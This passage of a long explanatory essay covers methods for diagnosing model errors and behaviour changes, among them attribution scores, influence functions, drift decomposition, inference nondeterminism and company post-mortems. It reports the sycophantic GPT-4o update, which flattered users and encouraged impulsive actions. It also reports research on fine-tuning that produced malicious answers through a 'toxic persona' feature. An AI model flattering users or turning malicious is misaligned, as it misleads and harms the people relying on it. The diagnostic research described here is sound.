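The cleanest test uses a function whose correct answers anyone can work out by hand. In the companion paper, Idé and Abe take f = 2cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂), a surface of regular hills and valleys, at the point x₁ = ½, x₂ = 0. The model predicts 0 there, so of the three outcomes they consider, 1 and −1 are deviations and 0 is not. LIME gives the scores (−2π, 0) for all three. Integrated gradients give (−2, 0) from one baseline and (−⅔, 8/3) from another, so the choice of baseline changes which input gets the larger score in magnitude. Shapley values are (0, 0) for every outcome. Likelihood compensation corrects x₁ by −⅙ when the outcome is 1, by +⅙ when it is −1, and by nothing when it is 0. These results confirm the theorem and show that the new scores respond to the outcome as intended. They cannot show that the scores find causes, because the deviations came only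 from the researchers' choice of y.

For real data, Idé and Abe trained a different kind of model on each of three public datasets and picked the five worst misses in each. They then checked how closely other methods agreed with likelihood compensation. One was the Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations an input lies from its own average and does not use the model or the outcome. In each cell below, the left number is the average overlap between the two methods' top quarter of inputs, and the right number is the average share of inputs whose signs do not conflict.

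| Data and model | LIME | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, random forest | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.27 / 0.74 |
| California house prices, boosted trees | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes progression, neural network | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.65 |

The model-based methods mostly pick out the same inputs as likelihood compensation but often differ on direction. Idé and Abe reasonably conclude that the older methods are still useful for selecting important inputs, but the agreement is little evidence that those inputs were responsible for the miss. Both LIME and likelihood compensation tend to give a high score to an input with a steep slope, such as a in the worked example, whether or not it contributed to the miss. The table also doesn't include the true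 causes, because nobody knew why these predictions had missed.

Individual cases are more informative. The worst miss in the California data was for a district with an unusually large number of people per household. The Z-score flagged this, but an unusual input doesn't necessarily explain a miss. Household size has little to do with house prices there, so every model-based method gave it almost no weight. Likelihood compensation attributed the miss to income, which was too low for houses that expensive.

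In the Boston data, Shapley values also varied with the choice of comparison group. Idé and Abe recomputed them ten times, each time comparing against a random sample of 100 districts, roughly what an analyst with limited data would have. For the number of rooms in one outlying district, the standard deviation across the ten runs was larger than the score.

### The office building in India

Idé and colleagues obtained a month of hourly data from an office building in India. A commercial tool predicted the building's energy use from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. The researchers first interviewed ten professionals about what they wanted explained. Their top two priorities were the uncertainty of forecasts and a diagnosis of past anomalies.

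The predictions were badly wrong on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The team could not use Shapley values or integrated gradients because it had no training data or natural baseline. LIME's scores repeated the same weekly pattern all month, however strong its sparsity penalty, and the Z-scores followed the weather. The team also computed likelihood compensation for each day from its 24 hourly readings, and those scores stood out on the bad days. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and the variables for Saturday and Sunday, showing that the building had used energy on a weekday as though it were the weekend.

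Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, and many people had taken the days around 19 October off. Idé and colleagues concluded that the building's equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar. They report that the professionals valued the result, and IBM has since built the method into a product.

This is the best evidence that the scores can help, because they pointed people to the right place to look. But they didn't identify the cause, because a method that scores a model's inputs can't attribute a miss to something that isn't an input. Someone had to see "like a weekend" and think to check a calendar. The experts' preferences also shaped the output, because the team set the penalties to highlight the number of variables the experts liked.

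### How certain is a score?

Likelihood compensation returns one number per input, with no margin of error. Its successor, generative perturbation analysis, which Idé and Abe published in 2023, returns a probability distribution instead. It starts with the assumption that the correction is probably close to zero, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each possible correction is, given the outcome. It also treats the noise level as unknown, which makes it less sensitive to an occasional extreme reading.

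The method produces a curve for each input. A narrow peak away from zero marks an input that would need a definite correction, and a broad, flat curve marks one that hardly matters. For the worst miss in the Boston data, the number of rooms and the share of low-status residents (the dataset's own term) dominated. BayLIME, an earlier attempt to add uncertainty to LIME, gave every input a curve of the same width, because its formula for the width does not involve the model. The method can also look for something several misses have in common. Three California districts had far higher prices than the model predicted, and the curve for latitude peaked sharply on the negative side, which means that all three would have looked more ordinary further south.

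The curves are too narrow because the method draws each input's curve with all the other corrections fixed at their most plausible values. In the worked example, if the noise is normal with a known variance of 1, this gives b's score of 0.5 a standard deviation of about 0.71. Letting the correction to a vary as well raises the standard deviation to 0.91, since a larger correction to b can compensate for a smaller one to a. This trade-off matters to users because the same ambiguity allowed the broken sensor to go unidentified.

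Even with an accurate curve, we could not tell whether the case is unusual or the model is wrong. Idé and Abe accept that the scores for the Boston district may not show whether it is a bargain or the model has learned the wrong relationship between rooms and price.

### Which training examples are responsible?

A developer who suspects the model can go back to the training data, which the building analyst could not do. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. Removing the example and retraining the model would answer this directly, but doing so for thousands of examples takes far too long. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the change without retraining.

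Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one example, and suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over n examples. Removing a training example z then changes the loss on the missed case by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(missed case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how strongly and in which direction z moves the parameters. H is the curvature of the average loss, which reflects how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. If the result is negative, the error would shrink without z, so z helped cause the miss; if it is positive, z reduced the error. Influence functions are not deviation-agnostic, because the loss on the missed case depends on its true outcome.

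The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that the parameters are fully trained, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang therefore compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and their correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training.

In their most useful experiment, Koh and Liang planted a fault in the training data and then searched for it. The data were the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, used to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The model trained on these records misclassified many other children. Its coefficients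 were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a child the model had got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Three of them had pushed the prediction towards the wrong answer, and the fourth, who had not been readmitted, had pushed it towards the right one. This is stronger evidence than the housing and diabetes comparisons, because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand.

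In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss or checking in random order. A bank could use the same method to find a clerk's error that listed a paying borrower as a defaulter, if the bank, not just its supplier, has the model's parameters and training records.

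Koh and Liang's estimate relies on the model changing very little, so they left open what happens when someone removes a whole group, such as every patient from one hospital. *MAGIC* (2025) defines data attribution more broadly, as predicting a model's output from any choice of weights on the training examples, with the removal of one record as a special case. A formula gives the exact answer in linear regression, but such a formula seldom exists for deep learning, so researchers look for a simpler function that approximates the answer.

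### Adding knowledge of causes

Recent surveys distinguish attribution scores from causal effects more sharply than many users do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These associations can be interpreted as causal only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often.

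One response is to stay with corrections and make no causal claim. Like likelihood compensation, *DCFO* (2025) looks for changes that would bring an outlier back into the normal region. But it works with a detector that flags cases in sparse parts of the data, so there is no missed prediction to explain. It explains why a case is unusual, which in the California district would have led back to household size.

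Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) instead state their assumptions in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*. Their method, SIREN, starts from a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others. It assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own independent noise. Subtracting what the causes account for leaves the noise, and an extreme noise value marks a likely root cause. SIREN then follows a path from normal noise values to the observed ones and adds up how much each variable's noise contributes to making the final outcome improbable. Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on simulated graphs and on data from cloud services and supply chains.

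The worked example shows what the graph adds. Suppose a and b are independent causes of y, and a, b and y's own noise each have a variance of 1. With a = 1, b = 0 and y = 15, the outcome is five above its average of 10. The input a accounts for two of those five, b for none, and y's own noise for three. A simple version of the calculation, using integrated gradients starting from zero noise, assigns 40% of the anomaly to a and 60% to y's own noise. The effect of a missing holiday would show up in y's own noise, a category that likelihood compensation does not include.

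SIREN, however, explains why an outcome is unusual compared with other outcomes, not why it differs from a prediction. With y = 9 the model still misses by three, but 9 is so close to the average of 10 that there is hardly any anomaly to explain. The method also needs a correct graph with no hidden common causes. Unemployment can cause both late payments and a default, so a bank that left it out of the graph could blame late payments for a default that unemployment caused.

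## Why did a deployed system's behaviour change?

A bank may find in December that its loan model is right less often than it was in January, although nobody has changed the code. The deviation here is a fall in average accuracy over many borrowers, measured against the model's own past performance.

Two kinds of drift can cause such a fall. Let P(X) be how common each combination of applicant characteristics is, and let P(Y | X) be the chance of each outcome for someone with given characteristics. In an input shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, more self-employed people apply, each as likely to repay as a similar person was last year. In a relation shift, P(Y | X) changes, perhaps because interest rates have risen and the same person is now more likely to default. Technical papers call an input shift "covariate shift" and a relation shift "concept drift" or "outcome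 shift".

An input shift can lower a model's accuracy even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with credit models, explains that the new applicants may be of a kind that was rare in the training data. The bank would then want more records of such applicants. After a relation shift, its old records are misleading and it needs recent ones.

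### Dividing a fall in accuracy

Suppose the model used to predict correctly whether a borrower would repay for 90% of borrowers, and now does so for 84%. The bank has two groups of borrowers, and the mix of people within each group has stayed the same.

| Group | Share before | Share now | Accuracy before | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 80% | 60% | 92% | 90% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 82% | 75% |

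With the new shares and the old accuracies, the model would get 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 82 = 88% right, so the input shift alone lowers accuracy by 2 points. With the old shares and the new accuracies, it would get 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87% right, so the relation shift alone lowers accuracy by 3 points. Together they reduce it by 6 points, one more than the sum, because the relation shift hurt accuracy most among the self-employed, whose share doubled.

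The extra point can't be clearly attributed to either shift. If we change the inputs first, they account for 2 points and the relation for the other 4. If we change the relation first, each accounts for 3. The Shapley value, which the previous section used to divide a prediction among inputs, averages the attributions from the two orders, giving 2.5 points to the input shift and 3.5 to the relation shift.

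Some methods instead fix the order in which causes are considered. The credit-risk framework first tests whether changes in the borrowers explain the decline, then attributes the rest to the model's own degradation. With these accuracies, that order would attribute 4 points of the decline to the relation shift. A bank deciding whether to rebuild its model should know which convention produced the number.

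Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, showed how to divide a change among many causes. They start from a causal graph and describe each variable by its causal mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. The distribution of all the variables together is then a product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

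An analyst can replace last year's version of one factor with this year's, keep the others fixed, and record the change in the quantity of interest, such as a retailer's average stock levels. The order of replacement affects the result here too, so Budhathoki and colleagues use the Shapley value.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the same idea to a model's average error. This changes the answer, because a large shift may not harm a particular model, a small one may ruin it, and some shifts improve performance. The calculation requires the model's error in situations that never occurred, such as the new age distribution with everything else as it was last year. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error by importance weighting. If people over 80 are twice as common in the new data, each old record of such a person counts double.

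Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They had removed older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the difference by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients. The experiment shows that the method can find a known shift and suggest a useful repair. It can't confirm the shares attributed to other factors, because the true causes of the rest of the difference were unknown.

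### What the division assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and observes every variable in it. They show why with a simple example in which a model predicts Y as φX. Suppose either that X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, or that Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In each case, the effect equals its cause plus noise. The average squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from the size of the increase whether to attribute all of it to X or to Y.

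They also assume that mechanisms change independently of one another and that the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. Importance weighting can give more weight to a rare kind of patient, but it can't supply a kind that the first hospital never treated. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that two samples from an unchanged mechanism will differ slightly by chance, so the method would attribute part of the change to that mechanism. They recommend testing each mechanism for change first and pooling the two samples where the test finds none.

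Later work relaxes these demands one at a time. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) doesn't need a detailed graph and gives confidence intervals for its estimates. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of rare or unseen cases from the effects of familiar but harder cases and of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) allows for hidden common causes and calculates bounds on an effect when the data can't determine its size.

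The arithmetic is easier for one person's estimate because the bank can run both versions of its model. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) splits the change in an estimate between the new inputs and the new model. Suppose an applicant's estimate rose from 8% to 12% after the bank updated the model and she changed jobs. The old model gives 10% for her new details, and the new model gives 9% for her old details. The new details then account for ½[(10 − 8) + (12 − 9)] = 2.5 percentage points of the rise, and the new model accounts for the other 1.5.

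### When the data pipeline is at fault

An average can also hide a much larger fall in accuracy for some people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) search for subgroups with a large fall in accuracy and then test which variables could explain it. When they moved a model that predicted unplanned returns to hospital from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's data. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both an input shift and a relation shift.

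That combination made the researchers suspect the variable's definition. They found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of visits from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a subgroup with a significant fall due to an input shift, which confirmed their finding.

Without such a check, a fault in the data pipeline can be mistaken for a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity drops because people are listening less, more of them will leave. But it may also drop because the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, even though the subscribers are as loyal as before. Because some active listeners now have zeros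 in their records, the fault looks like a relation shift, and an engineer might retrain the model when only the data needs fixing.

The service doesn't yet know who will leave, so it must estimate the model's current performance from old records. Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting for this, using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model picks out the leavers. The estimate was off by 0.01 when listeners had really changed, but by 0.16 when the matching had failed. When both happened, it was off by 0.11, while assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 0.06. Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old, labelled data, so engineers need to monitor the pipeline closely enough to know what broke.

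### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Developers of language models often change the system itself. *TRACE* (2026) analyses how performance on the original data changes when a new model replaces an old one, with separate terms for the difference between the models and the shift in their training data. For a chatbot, however, there is seldom a single true outcome to measure error against, so the reference point is usually the behaviour the developer intended.

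Detecting a change in a system's behaviour requires knowing how much its answers normally vary. The software picks each token, or piece of text, at random according to probabilities that the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice the answers often still differ.

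Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the thousands of small processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, but repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

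Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how output at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one case, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the chosen word changed. The rest of the answer can then change too. For a small reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. The contest has only 30 questions, so each changed result moves the score by more than 3 points. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

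Yuan and colleagues attribute the rounding differences to the unpredictable order of parallel operations, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab calls incomplete. The measurements by Yuan's team fit the batch-size explanation just as well, since the team also varied batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on a widely used program for running language models, also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem. The remedy is to rewrite the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Fixing the random seed is not enough because a seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

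One bad answer is weak evidence that a system has changed. To show a change, a user would have to repeat the prompt many times before and after the suspected date, and few users keep records of such tests.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

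According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April and spent the next two days watching early usage. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

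Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

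The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

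If OpenAI was right, the problem came largely from the interaction between the changes, like the extra point in the bank's 6-point loss. Restoring the old version confirmed that the update was responsible, but didn't show which part. To measure how much each of the three changes contributed, a team would need a model for each of the eight combinations, and OpenAI described no such experiment. The remedies it announced don't depend on that measurement. It added tests for sycophancy to the release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to training methods and system prompts.

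### Three bugs in Claude

A model can also behave differently when its parameters haven't changed. In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent, and found three bugs in the software and servers that run the model.

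| Bug | What went wrong | Extent | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A faulty speed setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days, Sonnet 4 for about a week | Rollback on 2 September |
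| Compiler bug, from 26 August | A fast search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong results | Haiku 3.5, possibly some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September, then an exact search |

More people noticed the routing error than one would expect from the percentages. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their load sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect that change with the jump in complaints.

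Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes a test task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

The compiler bug had the longest history. In December 2024 engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they released a rewrite meant to fix the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the fast search. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations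 ran beforehand and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic confirmed this cause more directly than OpenAI had confirmed its own. Its engineers wrote a short program that triggered the bug on Google's TPU chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there as a precaution. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, reported that the company had deployed a fix for each cause and saw no remaining problems.

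### Post-mortems from 2026

OpenAI later found out why its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared pairs of training answers to the same task, with and without the creature words, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

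OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, were reused in later training data. A search of that data found many examples. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality in March. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before anyone found the cause. This supports the view that the habit had spread into the model itself. A stricter test would be to train the same model with and without the suspect reward, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

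Anthropic received a second run of complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail.

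Several weeks of testing had found no harm in the new line of the system prompt. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line. Removing one part of a system to measure its effect, called ablation, isolates a cause much better than a rollback does. Still, this was a small drop on one test out of many, and it would be more convincing if Anthropic had also published its margin of error.

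### Looking inside the changed model

Some researchers look for the change in the model's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a model trained further on deliberately insecure computer code begins to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, called features, which are often easier to interpret. Then they compared the features before and after the extra training.

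Several features associated with badly behaved characters had become more active. The researchers named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered model reduced them, so the feature contributed to the change in behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

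This explains how a lesson about code could affect answers about other subjects, which neither the training records nor the answers reveal by themselves. But the researchers caused the change on purpose and knew which data had done it. A company investigating a release with a dozen simultaneous changes might find an overactive feature and still not know which change had activated it. (Asking the model why it behaved as it did raises the separate problem of whether its stated reasoning is faithful.)

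### Shares of blame and working fixes

A Shapley division splits a system's entire loss in performance among its causes, including the effects of interactions between them, and can show a bank which problem to tackle first. The shares are only as reliable as the causal graph and data used to calculate them. A fix tests a cause directly, but it can identify only what the engineers changed. If rolling back an update restores the earlier behaviour, for example, the cause could be anything in that update, so engineers learn more from a smaller change, such as removing one line of a prompt.

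A successful fix can also make a wrong diagnosis look correct. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 stopped the symptom, so its engineers reasonably believed that the mismatch in precision was the root cause. When they later removed the workaround, they found another fault that it had been masking. Outsiders are even less able to confirm a diagnosis, because the companies wrote these accounts of their own failures and nobody else can rerun the old systems to check them.

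When engineers can reverse a change, they should trust the result over the change's calculated share, as the researchers did with the hospital's emergency visits. But many causes of drift can't be reversed. A bank can't restore last year's interest rates to see whether its model recovers, so it has to act on the estimated shares, retrain the model, and wait months to learn whether the next borrowers repay as predicted.

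## How far can an explanation of a model be believed?

Unlike the scorecard's sum, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Researchers devised most of the well-known tests for such errors between 2018 and 2022, on models that were small by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended some of these tests to language models and explained some of the older results.

### Six methods, one prediction

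For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work at American companies. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

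The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on models for four datasets. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods put in the same position. On a classifier of news stories, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the result depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP scored regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the picture, scored pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

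Krishna and colleagues also asked people how they dealt with disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had met the problem and answered, seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and two used a measure of how well each explanation fitted the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, are the paper's 86% who relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

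Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to compute the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of varying the inputs. Nearly all the interviewees accepted that scores from different methods are not comparable as numbers, but most still expected the methods to rank the inputs in the same order. LIME and Shapley values both correctly describe the model f = 10 + 2a + b, in which a and b average 0, but they rank its inputs differently at a = 1 and b = 5. LIME ranks a first because its scores are the slopes, 2 for a and 1 for b. Shapley values also count how far each input lies from its average, so the scores are 2 and 5, and b ranks first.

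Some disagreement between explanation methods is only noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that repeated LIME runs on the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as repeated SHAP runs. Someone who runs LIME once cannot tell how much of its difference from SHAP is due to chance.

### Equally good models with different reasons

The reasons can also change when a bank retrains its model. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information about applicants. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio, although both predict equally well. To avoid being wrong about one of the models, a ranking of the inputs by importance must either change between runs or report a tie.

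Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between inputs whose order keeps changing.

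How much this matters depends on who is asking. The bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant, so a ranking faithful to that model answers her question even if next month's version would rank the factors differently. It matters more to an auditor checking whether the bank's models use income as a stand-in for race, because the auditor's conclusion may not hold after the next training run.

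An explanation also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that had made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs differed, and in 8.0% the models shared none of the top three. The paper ruled out sampling noise by using a version of SHAP that returns the same scores every time. In some cases, sex was among the top three inputs for a logistic regression, which is a kind of weighted sum, but not for a model built from many decision trees. Each explanation may be true of its own model.

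### Maps that ignore the model

For image classifiers, an explanation is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning should change completely.

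Maps of the model's plain slopes passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses the slopes at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes when working back through the network, failed because its map stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed for the same reason. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, lost all relation to the original almost immediately.

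In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People had found these maps convincing because a bird's outline is a sensible thing to highlight in a picture of a bird.

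Later work weakened the test but did not overturn its premise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so the method's earlier failure was partly due to the choice of task.

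Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that noise does extremely well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed why a faithful map can stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In their own experiments, they blurred the regions that each map marked as important and recorded how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation did better on this blurring test than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

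Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters, and object only to ranking methods by how much their maps change when those parameters are randomised. The test is still useful as a warning. If a map hardly changes under complete randomisation on the user's own task, it should not be used to find faults in the model, but a map that changes may still be mostly noise.

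### Would a higher income help?

An attribution method can compute its scores correctly and still not answer the question people use them for. Suppose income has a score of +5 percentage points in the explanation of the applicant's 12% estimate. She might conclude that earning a little more would reduce the estimate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that in general she cannot draw this conclusion from the score.

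The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range she is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with bends outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them attribution scores show how the output responds to the input.

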